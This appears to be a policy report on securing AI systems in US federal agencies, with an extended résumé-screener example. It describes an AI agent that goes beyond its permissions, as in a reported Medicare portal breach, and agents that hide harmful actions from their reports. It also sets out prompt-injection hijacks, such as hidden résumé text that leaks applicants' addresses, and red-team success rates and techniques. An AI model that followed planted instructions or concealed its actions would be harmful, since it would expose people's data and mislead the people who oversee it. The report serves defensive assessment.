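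Of the five criteria, only the one on data concerns the model. It requires the provider to guarantee that anything a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise, which limits leaks through data extraction. None of the criteria covers how often an outsider can manipulate the assistant, although it would read e-mails and documents for thousands of federal workers. The criteria decided which providers went first and were not meant to replace the security assessment, so this gap would matter little if the assessment covered manipulation.

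The first service on the list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Its low-level authorization was planned for completion by early November 2025 but was delayed. In December, after a government shutdown, FedRAMP (2025) reported that three AI services had met the criteria and would probably finish in January. FedRAMP said it would itself act as the independent assessor for these services, which it had never done before. It also offered to have its assessment team go through the packages with agencies.

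### What the evidence on ChatGPT covers

On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets an agency's own software call OpenAI's models. FedRAMP lists it as a Class C service certified under the 20x pilot. The marketplace entry showed one agency authorization, but FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures in July, so actual use may be wider. The entry also gives January 9, 2026 as the certification date, which probably refers to the earlier approval at the Low level.

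Agencies can use an online portal to review the scope of the assessment, the division of security duties between OpenAI and its customers, the supported features and the validation results. The table sorts the evidence for an agency that wants to build its résumé summarizer on the service.

| Evidence | What it shows about the hosting service | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators on networks, accounts and logs | Who can reach the servers, and whether OpenAI would notice an intruder | That outsiders will have trouble replacing the weights |
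| Cryptographic integrity checks | Nobody has altered the software since OpenAI installed it | The same for the weights file, if OpenAI includes it |
| Assessment scope and list of outside resources | Which systems handle agency data | Whether the service depends on another company's model |
| Feature and model list | Which functions the agency may use | Which models the agency may call |
| Promise not to train on customer data | How OpenAI may use what staff upload | Résumés won't turn up in a later model's answers |
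| Vulnerability detection | Flaws in the servers and software | Prompt injection, if OpenAI treats it as a vulnerability |

Most entries in the last column are about custody of the model. They help show that the agency gets the model OpenAI meant to supply, which protects against an insider swapping the weights. They don't show how that model handles a résumé that contains a hidden instruction.

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that reads a résumé handles that data, so the weights of the running copy should be in scope. It is less clear whether OpenAI's training computers are. They process none of the agency's files, so a provider could reasonably leave them out, much as the résumé screener's authorization boundary leaves out the contractor's training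 computers. In that case, nobody in the FedRAMP process checks the training data for poisoning.

The definition of federal customer data creates another difficulty, because it covers what an agency uploads, stores or otherwise supplies to the service. A planted instruction that sends applicants' addresses to a stranger clearly harms this data. But one that makes a summary of an applicant too flattering doesn't change or expose any résumé, and the summary was produced by the service rather than supplied by the agency. A provider could argue that the second attack is outside its FedRAMP duties, even though it could lead the agency to hire the wrong person.

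FedRAMP doesn't cover software that a cloud provider delivers for an agency to install on its own computers. The same reasoning applies to a model whose weights an agency downloads and hosts. Even if the agency's cloud platform is certified, the model isn't, so all the evidence about the model has to come from the developer or the agency's own tests.

### No indicator tests the model under attack

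None of the 46 indicators mentions an AI model, prompt injection or adversarial testing. FedRAMP lists related SP 800-53 controls for nearly all of them, but does not include CA-8 (penetration testing).

The indicators list six of the 11 controls that NIST drafted for predictive AI in January 2026: AC-6 on least privilege, CM-2 on baseline configurations, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, SA-11(2) on threat modeling, SC-7(10) on exfiltration and SI-4(2) on automated monitoring. The five they omit include SA-15(1), which would have the developer set a measurable standard for the model. The listed controls are only references, and the provider has to achieve the result in the indicator. An indicator on limiting network traffic, for example, will not lead a provider to test whether a model repeats its training data.

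FedRAMP's rules outside the indicators come closer. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to look for weaknesses of all kinds, and criticizes earlier guidance for dealing mostly with flaws on the CVE list. It lists penetration testing and bug bounties as suitable techniques. In October 2026 FedRAMP linked this rule for Class C services to CA-8 and two of its enhancements, one of which concerns red team exercises. A conscientious AI company could treat a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability under this rule, estimate the harm to agencies and reduce it step by step. Where a full fix is impossible, as it generally is for a language model, the rule tells providers to make partial fixes promptly and keep reducing the risk.

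But the rule introduces its list of techniques with "such as", so a company could satisfy it by scanning its servers and hiring testers to break into its network, without attacking the model. The authorizing official at the résumé agency should therefore ask OpenAI whether its tests under this rule included prompt injection and, if so, what the attack success rate was, although FedRAMP doesn't require the company to have that figure.

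The agency can also run its own test, as long as it attacks the federal version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that federal customers use a separate internet address and may get models and features at different times from commercial customers. Web search in the federal version of ChatGPT also uses stored copies of pages instead of live ones. That makes it harder for an attacker to show the model one page and a human another at the moment of the search, but any instruction planted before OpenAI copied the page will still be in the copy.

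Many agencies will use AI models through another company's product. For example, a human resources platform with a FedRAMP certification might send each résumé to a language model that a different company runs. The platform's provider must document how it uses the outside model, why it needs it, and what it does to limit harm to agency data. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP marketplace pages have had a tab that lists these outside resources and shows which have their own certification. Agencies can use the tab to quickly learn that a product relies on an outside model and whose model it is.

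### Bills of materials and the training record

A software bill of materials (SBOM) normally gives the name, version and supplier of each component. The résumé screener's SBOM might list a web framework, a library that extracts text from PDF files and a numerical library. When someone reports a flaw in the PDF library, the agency can search the SBOMs of all its systems and find within minutes which ones to patch. Without SBOMs, staff have to ask every supplier whether its product uses the library.

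The list does this job for the software around a model. An entry for the model itself, such as "screener weights, version 3" with a cryptographic hash, would let the agency confirm that it received the right file, but a search for known flaws would find nothing. A useful bill of materials for a model has to describe how the model was made, including the model the contractor started from, the datasets, the training software and who supplied each. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common SBOM formats, have fields for models and datasets.

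Such a record would be most useful when one model is built from another. Suppose a contractor builds the summary tool by adapting a free model, which its publisher had adapted from another. If researchers discover a backdoor in the oldest of the three, it may have survived both rounds of further training. Complete records let an agency find the affected tool by name, when it might otherwise not know that the three models are related. The record is still limited by what the supplier knows, and a company that trained on billions of web pages can't vouch for each one.

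NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) adds AI practices to the agency's general framework for secure software development. It recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, track where the data came from and document which data has no known origin, protect model weights against unauthorized access and changes, and include adversarial examples in training and testing. Documenting unknown origins is the most realistic of these practices because it gives buyers information even when the developer's records are incomplete.

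SP 800-218A is guidance that a supplier can ignore unless a contract requires it. The agency with the résumé screener could write the guidance's practice on data into its contract, then ask the contractor which years of résumés it used and what its search for poisoned records found, both in writing. An agency buying access to a finished commercial model can only ask whether the developer followed the guidance.

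### The end of mandatory attestations

OMB's memorandums M-22-18 and M-23-16 required agencies to get a signed statement from a software producer that it followed certain secure development practices before they used its products. OMB rescinded both on January 23, 2026, with memorandum M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB as calling the old system "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also said the system kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and neglected insecure hardware.

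Agency heads remain responsible for the security of the software and hardware on their networks. They must keep complete inventories of both and write assurance policies based on their own risks. They may keep using the attestation form, and may require producers to supply a current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, OMB advises agencies that want an SBOM to ask for one that describes the system as it runs. That is sensible because a cloud provider may replace components every day, and a list from the last product release would soon be wrong.

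OMB's criticism of the attestation form has some merit. Producers vouched for their own practices once, in general terms, and the form drew on the general framework for secure software rather than the AI supplement. A contractor could truthfully attest to careful programming and still have trained the screener on poisoned résumés. The government therefore lost little direct evidence about AI systems when it dropped the requirement.

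OMB's change removed a common minimum for suppliers. Previously, a supplier that refused to sign risked losing the whole federal market, which gave even small agencies leverage. Now a small agency has to negotiate by itself with companies many times its size. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that suppliers can no longer rely on one standard framework and have to follow each agency's requirements separately. If 40 agencies each write a slightly different questionnaire about training data, the paperwork OMB objected to could come back in 40 versions. In February, the firm said the practical effect remained to be seen.

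The change also leaves an odd difference in the evidence agencies get about the same model. An agency that calls the model through a certified cloud service can see evidence in a standard form, with automated checks every few days in Class C. An agency that installs the model on its own servers has more control, including over which version it runs, but gets only the evidence it asks for about how the developer built the model.

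### Contract terms

OMB's main rules on buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion to M-25-21. It applies to contracts solicited from about October 2025 onward. Agencies must bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. They must also arrange to monitor the AI's performance during the contract and guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere.

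The right to monitor matters most to a security assessor. Without a clause that allows it, a vendor's standard terms of use may forbid customers to attack the product, and the vendor could suspend an agency's account for sending 3,000 hostile prompts to a chat assistant. The résumé agency's contract could allow such tests in writing, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and oblige the vendor to keep the old version available until the agency has tested the new one. OMB leaves these details to the agency.

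In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard AI clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of ready-made contracts from which agencies buy commercial products, including the prioritized chat assistants. The clause would bar contractors from training models on government data and require them to use American AI systems. GSA was still taking comments that spring. Because every vendor in the catalog would have to accept the clause, small agencies would have more bargaining power than when each writes its own terms. But the same wording would have to suit products as different as a chat assistant and a résumé screener.

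### Section 1513 and defense contractors

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to go further than civilian agencies. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defense act covers the department's own AI security policy, and section 1513 covers its contractors. The text of section 1513, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, then amend its contracting rules so that companies must follow it. The duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department.

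The definition of what these companies must protect is unusually broad. It includes the model's source code, weights, training data, methods and algorithms, as well as the software used to evaluate whether the model is trustworthy. Including the evaluation software makes sense because an attacker who alters it could make a poisoned model pass its tests. The framework must also cover insider threats, data poisoning and theft. For a Navy version of the résumé screener, the contractor would have explicit AI security duties for its training computers, whereas a civilian agency has to negotiate for such duties.

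Security must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology. For the highest-risk systems, the department has to design requirements against the most capable attackers, with protection similar to that of national security systems. For lower-risk systems, the requirements should be narrowly tailored to the task, so a company that only stores a model shouldn't face the same list as the one that trained it. The Navy's screener would presumably be near the low end, because a stolen copy would help some applicants cheat but would hardly threaten national security. A stolen targeting model, by contrast, could show an enemy how to hide.

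Like section 1512, this section doesn't mention evasion. It lists "adversarial tampering", but Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) interprets this as deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes. An applicant who adds keywords to a résumé compromises none of these. The department could interpret the term more broadly.

Congress wants the framework to extend existing programs, especially the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses the security of defense contractors that handle certain regulated data. This spares companies a second certification system. However, CMMC was built to protect information on a contractor's network, so it suits weights and training data much better than a model's behavior. The department must also weigh the benefit of each new requirement against any resulting slowdown in AI development, so companies can cite the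 statute to argue against the stricter ones.

The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only an update to Congress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act and became final in autumn 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would arrive around 2031. They should be quicker, since much of the compliance system now exists. Still, a company bidding on a defense AI contract in December 2026 can't yet read the requirements it may have to meet during the contract.

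### Outside auditors for six companies

The newest commitments come from AI developers. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

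So no agency can penalize a company that misses the December deadline, and a company can withdraw. The auditors are also to start a month before there are common standards to audit against, which is a little strange. An auditor hired in December could use that month to learn how the company works, and could also help set expectations that the standards then have to accommodate.

How useful these audits are to an authorizing official depends on whether agencies receive the reports and whether the reports cover resistance to manipulation. An audit of internal controls might confirm that a company tests each model before release but leave out the attack success rate. An agency that wants that figure can ask for it in the contract, and the company's outside auditor could check it. The contractor that built the résumé screener is not one of the six, so its agency gets no auditor unless it pays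 for one.

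## Security requirements for AI agents

Suppose the agency gives its résumé summarizer its own account and tools to open the mailbox where applications arrive, search the applicant database, and send e-mail from the hiring office's address. The summarizer is now an AI agent. When a summarizer without tools follows a hidden instruction, it misleads the person who reads the summary. The agent can do anything its account permits, so the same prompt injection can make it send the agency's records to a stranger. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

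### How a résumé takes over the agent

A personnel specialist asks an AI agent to summarize the day's job applications and e-mail each applicant to confirm receipt. One résumé contains instructions, hidden in white text, to collect the other applicants' home addresses, e-mail them to the résumé's author, and leave this out of the summary.

The software around the model opens the résumé and adds its text to the model's input, after the operator's instructions and the specialist's request. If the model follows the planted text, its next output is a request to search the database for every applicant. The software confirms that the agent's account has permission to search the database, runs the search, and adds the results to the input. The model's next output is an e-mail containing the list, which the software sends because the account also has permission to send e-mail. The model then writes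 an ordinary summary, so the specialist sees nothing wrong.

AI agents can be vulnerable to what security engineers call a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and their Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, gives an example from purchasing. An intruder compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's broad rights. The intruder steals no password, every permission check works correctly, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted account did everything.

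### What the existing controls do

NIST wrote SP 800-53 before AI agents were common, but several of its controls cover processes that act on behalf of users, which include AI agents.

| Control | In the résumé case | Effect on the hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The account can open only the application the agent is working on | Limits the damage |
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | The software refuses any tool call outside the account's permissions | Limits the damage |
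| Identification (IA-2, IA-9) | The agent has its own identity, linked to the specialist who started it | Records who acted, and lets the agency shut off one agent |
| Logging and log review (AU-2, AU-6) | The search and the e-mail appear in the logs | Only records it |
| Human approval | The specialist must release each e-mail | Limits the damage if the specialist notices |

None of these controls prevents the hijack, which happens when the model follows the planted text. Filtering incoming text and training the model better can prevent some hijacks, but both fail against some attackers.

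Least privilege gives the most protection here. If the agent can read only one application at a time, it has no list of addresses to leak. Limiting its e-mail to addresses on application forms wouldn't stop this attacker, who is an applicant. It would be safer to let the agent choose only an applicant and one of a few fixed messages, with no way to add its own text.

Such tight limits are possible because the agency knows in advance what the agent has to do. A general office assistant might need almost any file on a given day. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, lists as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using credentials that expire when a job ends and checking permissions at every request.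 If permissions are checked only at start-up, an agent can keep rights it should have lost.

Access enforcement applies the limits the agency has chosen, and it has to run in ordinary code that the model can't change. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal told a conference in October, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). He recommended a gateway that monitors the agent's inputs and outputs and can cut off its access. His company sells security products, but his advice fits the tests in which only filters outside the model held up.

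An agent needs its own identity. Otherwise it runs under the specialist's login, with all the specialist's rights. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at the same event that he would not give an agent his own privileges. If several agents share one key, the agency can't tell from the logs which of them sent an e-mail, and revoking the key stops them all. Every baseline includes IA-2, which links each user's identity to the processes acting for that user, but none includes IA-9, which covers identifying services and applications.

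The log in the résumé case would show that the agent searched the database and sent an e-mail, both routine actions. To recognize the hijack, a reviewer has to connect the e-mail with the résumé the agent had just read, so the log must also record which documents entered the model's input. Such logs are long and repetitive, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges. The Centre also advises agencies not to give agents write access to the logs.

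Human approval can stop the e-mail before it is sent. If the agent writes to 5,000 applicants and a specialist spends 30 seconds on each message, approval takes about 42 hours. The specialist would probably notice a list of home addresses, but might miss one odd sentence in the 3,000th message. Requiring approval only for messages that depart from a fixed text would save most of that time. SP 800-53 enhancement AC-3(2) requires two people to approve chosen actions, but no baseline includes it.

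Officials disagree about how much human approval is practical. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the October conference that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cuts to staff and contract support, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Rojas has the better case on routine confirmations, since people who approve thousands of harmless messages soon stop reading them. Human approval is easier to justify for a rejection letter, which is hard to take back.

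### Why access control can't tell the two requests apart

When the software checks a tool call, it looks at the account making the call, the requested action and what the action affects. If the specialist really had asked the agent to e-mail a list of addresses to a colleague, the account and the tools would be the same as in the attack. The difference would be which sentence led the model to make the request. The software has no reliable record of that, because the model computes each piece of output from all the text in its input.

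The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to check the rights of the person behind the request as well as the program's. In another case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." This check would stop the deletion, because the insider has no right to delete those logs. It would not help in the résumé case, because the software treats the specialist as the person behind the request, and the specialist is allowed to search the database and send e-mail.

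Developers can put markers around untrusted text, such as a résumé, and train the model to treat everything between the markers as data. This training makes hijacks rarer, but attackers can write fake markers of their own. In a 2026 competition, imitation formatting and separators were among the more successful techniques against both Claude and GPT models.

The software can still identify which documents it has loaded, even if it can't determine which one influenced the output. It could therefore block the e-mail tool once a stranger's text has entered the input. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the sources of an agent's data for decisions like this.

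A stricter design splits the work between two agents. One reads résumés and has no tools. It can return only an applicant number and one of three codes, such as "complete", "document missing" or "needs a person". The other sends the matching standard message and never sees a résumé. A planted instruction could still produce the wrong code, but it couldn't leak anyone's address. However, neither agent could answer an unusual question from an applicant. The summaries would also have to come from a separate tool, which a résumé could still trick into overpraising the applicant.

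### CAISI's hijacking experiments

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, contains the first detailed government measurements of agent hijacking. CAISI tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent is given a legitimate task and encounters data containing a harmful instruction. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

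Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of the office tasks, then measured them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent, so an agency that relied on the first figure would have underestimated its risk. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know an agency's system in detail.

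CAISI also added harmful tasks that AgentDojo lacked. In one, the agent sends a personalized e-mail to everyone the user is meeting that day, with a link that the attacker could control. A hijacked hiring agent could send similar e-mails to applicants, who would have good reason to trust a message from a government address.

Trying each of five harmful tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. An applicant who applies for 25 openings gets a similar number of attempts. Success rates varied widely by task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often and could do great harm, while a scheme to steal files, delete the originals and demand a ransom worked much less often. An official reading such a report should look at the rates for the actions the agency's own agent can take.

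All of these numbers describe a model that is now two years old, and newer ones resist the old attacks much better.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., March 2026), a larger follow-up, analyzes a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and encountered an attacker's text in a source such as an e-mail or a web page. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer.

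Participants in the contest hijacked all 13 models tested: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign 70B. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked even Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the main results. Most models ran with reasoning mode off, so the rates may not hold for an agency that leaves it on.

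Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16 percent of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final answer also hid the action well enough to count. A specialist who read only the agent's summary would have missed the concealed actions.

In other ways the contest made things easy for the attackers. They could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the 0.5 percent rate counts every failed draft as an attempt, so it understates the risk to an agency whose attackers can refine an attack before using it. When the researchers reran attacks that had already worked, the attacks succeeded again at least half the time against the Claude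 and GPT models.

If 100 applicants each plant a new, untested instruction in a résumé that the agent reads, between zero and nine of them would hijack the agent at the contest's rates. If they all copy an instruction that already works on that model in a similar setting, 50 or more could succeed.

NIST's finding that attacks on robust models often work on weaker ones comes from this contest. The 44 attacks in the researchers' test set that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 percent on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which included the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A smaller family, in which the commands followed harmless material such as a job application, also worked on nine models.

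Developers of several tested models sponsored the contest and have co-authors on the paper, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which limits any bias in where they put their effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the center helped design the analysis and will receive contest data for its own tests. The developers received the attacks on their own models and can train against them, so the contest's rates may not hold for the models an agency can buy now. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone won't be enough and call for designs that, like the two-agent design, keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does.

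### An agent that went beyond its permissions

An agent can also exceed its authority without any planted text. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

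TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, as disclosed by four AI companies between July and October. About half of the cases reached an outside party. The writer, who co-founded a security company, thinks the true number of cases is over 80.

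Limits on an agent's permissions and network access work the same way in such a case as in a hijack, because they don't depend on why the agent made the request. If the software lets an agent connect only to a short list of addresses, it can't reach a foreign government's portal, whether an attacker or the model's error sent it there. The Medicare case also shows that an agency can need protection from agents it doesn't run, so its portals have to block an outsider's agent just as they block a human intruder.

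### What is in force and what is still a plan

As far as public documents show, federal agencies have no binding security rules written specifically for agents, so the general rules apply. OMB appears not to have issued a memorandum on agents as of early December 2026. The résumé agent needs an ATO and must meet the moderate baseline. If its output is a principal basis for rejecting applicants, M-25-21 also requires the seven practices, including human oversight.

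The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that the six cyber agencies released at the end of April. CISA can issue directives that bind civilian agencies, but it released this as guidance, and NSA (2026) only encourages organizations, including those in the defense sector, to adopt it. The joint guidance's strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The résumé agent handles thousands of home addresses and work histories, so an agency that followed that recommendation literally wouldn't deploy it. Deploying it anyway would break no rule, though the authorizing official ought to record the reason.

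The ten incident practices from October are also voluntary. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed under that definition. The hijacking of the résumé agent would therefore not be a control incident, although the leak of addresses could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

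| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Use for the résumé agent |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 baselines | In force | Requires least privilege, access enforcement and logging |
| M-25-21 | In force | Requires human oversight if the use is high-impact |
| Joint guidance on agents, April 2026 | Voluntary | Advises against sensitive tasks, and lists safeguards |
| Incident practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | Suggests ways to contain an agent during tests |
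| New edition of NIST's attack taxonomy | Draft, open for comment until December 18 | Will describe attacks on agents |
| NIST's paper on agent identity | Draft, comments closed April 2 | Asks questions, and sets no requirements |
| Agent overlay (IR 8605D) | Planned, no draft | Would select controls for single agents and groups |

If NIST goes ahead with the project described in the paper by Booth and colleagues, it would test existing standards on agents inside an organization, demonstrate the results in its laboratories, and produce a practice guide. One of these standards is OAuth, in which a service issues a digital token that lets a program do specified things on a user's behalf. A token could let the résumé agent read the mailbox without having the specialist's password. But the token would remain valid if the agent were hijacked, so better identity standards would mostly help agencies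 limit and trace the damage. The paper also includes questions about which controls would prevent prompt injection and which would reduce its effects afterward. The project would not initially cover agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help the owner of a portal like Australia's.

In February NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry standards, support open protocols and fund research on agent security and identity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported that guidance would follow in the coming months. Responses to a separate request for information, which closed in March, will inform voluntary guidelines, according to CAISI.

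The overlay would fit most directly into an ATO because it would name controls that an assessor can check. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single agent as a system that plans and acts with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent system as several agents that also coordinate their actions. Coordination complicates access control because one agent may accept another's message as a trusted request. A hijacked résumé reader could therefore pass the attacker's instruction to an agent with broader access rights.

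In its January 2026 outline, NIST planned to release the agent overlay last. The outline's draft text for AC-6 has no guidance on models that choose their own tool calls.

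## Monitoring, model updates and incidents after deployment

The tests behind an authorization to operate (ATO) evaluate a system as it was on the day of the test. Afterward, administrators install patches, the contractor delivers new weights, and, if the system scores applicants, they find out which words raise their scores. Agencies must keep monitoring a system for as long as it runs, but most of their tools monitor the software around the model rather than the model itself.

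### What monitoring covers on an ordinary system

The continuous monitoring control in SP 800-53, CA-7, is in the baseline at every impact level. "Continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so an agency might check some things every minute and others once a year.

A vulnerability scanner reports missing patches on the résumé screener's servers. A configuration tool compares the settings with an approved list and raises an alert if they differ, for example because someone has opened a network port. Other software searches the logs for signs of an intruder, such as a hundred failed logins in a minute. These checks work because someone can say in advance what the right answer is, which nobody can do for the score of a résumé that hasn't arrived yet.

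The Department of Defense also requires monitoring of its AI systems and at least one review of their security controls each year. An authorizing official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but must document and justify the choice in both the POA&M and a formal exception to policy.

### What to watch in the model

The department's 2025 guide lists drift among the threats to a model in use. Drift means that the inputs, or the relationship between inputs and correct answers, no longer match what the model learned in training. The guide also calls for monitoring that can detect both junk data sent to influence the outputs and hostile queries meant to make the monitoring too expensive. It sets no thresholds, and leaves it to the department's chief digital and AI office and the system owners to decide how often to check performance and what level is acceptable. M-25-21's monitoring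 practice for high-impact uses has no thresholds either.

A shift in inputs is the easiest thing to measure because it doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Banks that score borrowers often use the population stability index. To compute it for the screener, the agency would divide the scores into bands and sum (q − p) × ln(q / p) over all bands, where p is a band's share of last year's applicants and q is its share of this year's.

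| Score | Last year | This year | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 50 percent | 30 percent | 0.10 |
| 40 to 69 | 30 percent | 30 percent | 0 |
| 70 to 100 | 20 percent | 40 percent | 0.14 |
| Total | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.24 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index value above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 is a major shift. The index doesn't identify the cause. This year's applicants may be better, they may have written their résumés with chatbots, or the contractor may have replaced the model's weights.

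To check whether the scores are still accurate, managers have to rate some résumés without seeing the scores. These résumés must be chosen at random, because the people the agency interviews are the ones the model favored. Suppose the screener normally misjudges 10 percent of résumés and the rate rises to 14 percent. If the agency accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, it would detect the rise only a little more than half the time with a sample of 200 résumés, and about 98 percent of the time with a sample of 1,000. At 15 minutes per résumé, the larger sample would take managers 250 hours instead of 50.

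Unusual queries are harder to define, and an alarm based on volume would miss someone copying the linear screener. A better sign is one account repeatedly submitting the same résumé with a few words changed. Someone searching for high-scoring words would do this constantly, and personnel staff have little reason to.

### When every control passes

Suppose someone discovers a phrase that raises a résumé's score and posts it online. Of the 5,000 applicants for the next job, 60 paste it into their résumés, and 40 of those 60 rank in the top 50.

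| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan (RA-5) | No overdue patches | The phrase doesn't exploit a flaw in the software |
| Settings (CM-6) | Match the approved list | Nobody changed a setting |
| File integrity (SI-7) | The weights file is intact | The model is the one the agency tested |
| Log review (AU-6) | Ordinary logins and uploads | The 60 applicants used the form as intended |
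| Stability index | About 0.001 | The 60 are only 1.2 percent of the applicants |
| Random sample of 200 résumés | Normal error rate | It contains two or three of the 60 |

Four-fifths of the interviews would go to people who used the phrase, even though the agency ran two checks on the model as well as the usual ones on the server. To catch the problem, the agency would have to look at the applicants the model selected. A short program could list phrases that are common in the top 50 résumés and rare in the others, and it would find this one in 80 percent of the top résumés and 0.4 percent of the rest. The program would miss the problem if each applicant found different wording. The agency would then have to rely on interviewers noticing that the candidates were weaker than their scores suggested.

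### Model changes and reauthorization

Adding a model to an approved Defense system typically does not require a new authorization. The model still goes through the Assess Only process, which adds the model's evidence to the system's existing authorization package. The authorizing official ultimately decides whether the system needs a new authorization, and the Department of Defense says it should get one if the system's risk posture has changed.

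This is reasonable for a screener that the contractor retrains every year, because a full authorization after each retraining would take a long time and mostly re-examine an unchanged server. But the official has to know whether the risk changed, and the department's explicit instruction for a new model is to scan it for vulnerabilities and insecure code. A scan will usually show no difference between the old and new weights. The package is also supposed to include test results, but the guide doesn't say that the team must repeat an attack on the model. A program could therefore compare two clean scans and conclude that nothing important had changed.

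Programs are also supposed to decide, before deploying a system, what conditions will lead them to retrain the model. The Navy could set a rule to retrain its screener when the error rate in the random sample passes 13 percent, and name the person who makes that decision. Without such a rule, the contractor might retrain whenever it was convenient, or not at all.

A measured attack success rate applies only to the weights that the testers attacked, and retraining can raise or lower it. An agency that has kept the test résumés, the attack programs and the pass limit can repeat the test after retraining with little extra work, though it should also look for new attacks.

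| Change | How the agency would know | What happens to earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to the web form | It installs the patch | Tests of the model still hold |
| New numerical library | It installs the library | Accuracy needs a quick check |
| New operator's instructions for the summary tool | It writes them | Prompt injection tests need repeating |
| New weights from the contractor | The file's hash changes | All tests of the model need repeating |
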